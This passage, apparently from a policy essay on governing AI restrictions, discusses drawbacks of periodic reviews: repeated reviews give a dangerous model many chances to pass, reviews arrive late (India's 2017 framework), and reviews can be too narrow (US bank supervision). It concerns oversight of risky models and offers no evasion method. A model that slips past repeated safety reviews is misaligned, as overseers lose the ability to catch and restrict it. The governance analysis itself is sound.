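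Reviews also have drawbacks. Quarterly reviews over five years would give a dangerous model the 20 chances to pass discussed above, so reviewers should add new results to the old ones instead of starting afresh. Reviews can come late. India's 2017 framework was due for review after three years, but its replacement came after more than four and a half, with a pandemic in between. Reviews can also be too narrow. US supervisors must periodically check whether the restrictions on an undercapitalized bank are achieving their purpose, which is useful, but a restriction can work as intended on a bank that never needed it. Reviewers of AI restrictions should therefore also ask whether they would impose the restriction today, given what they have learned since the alarm.
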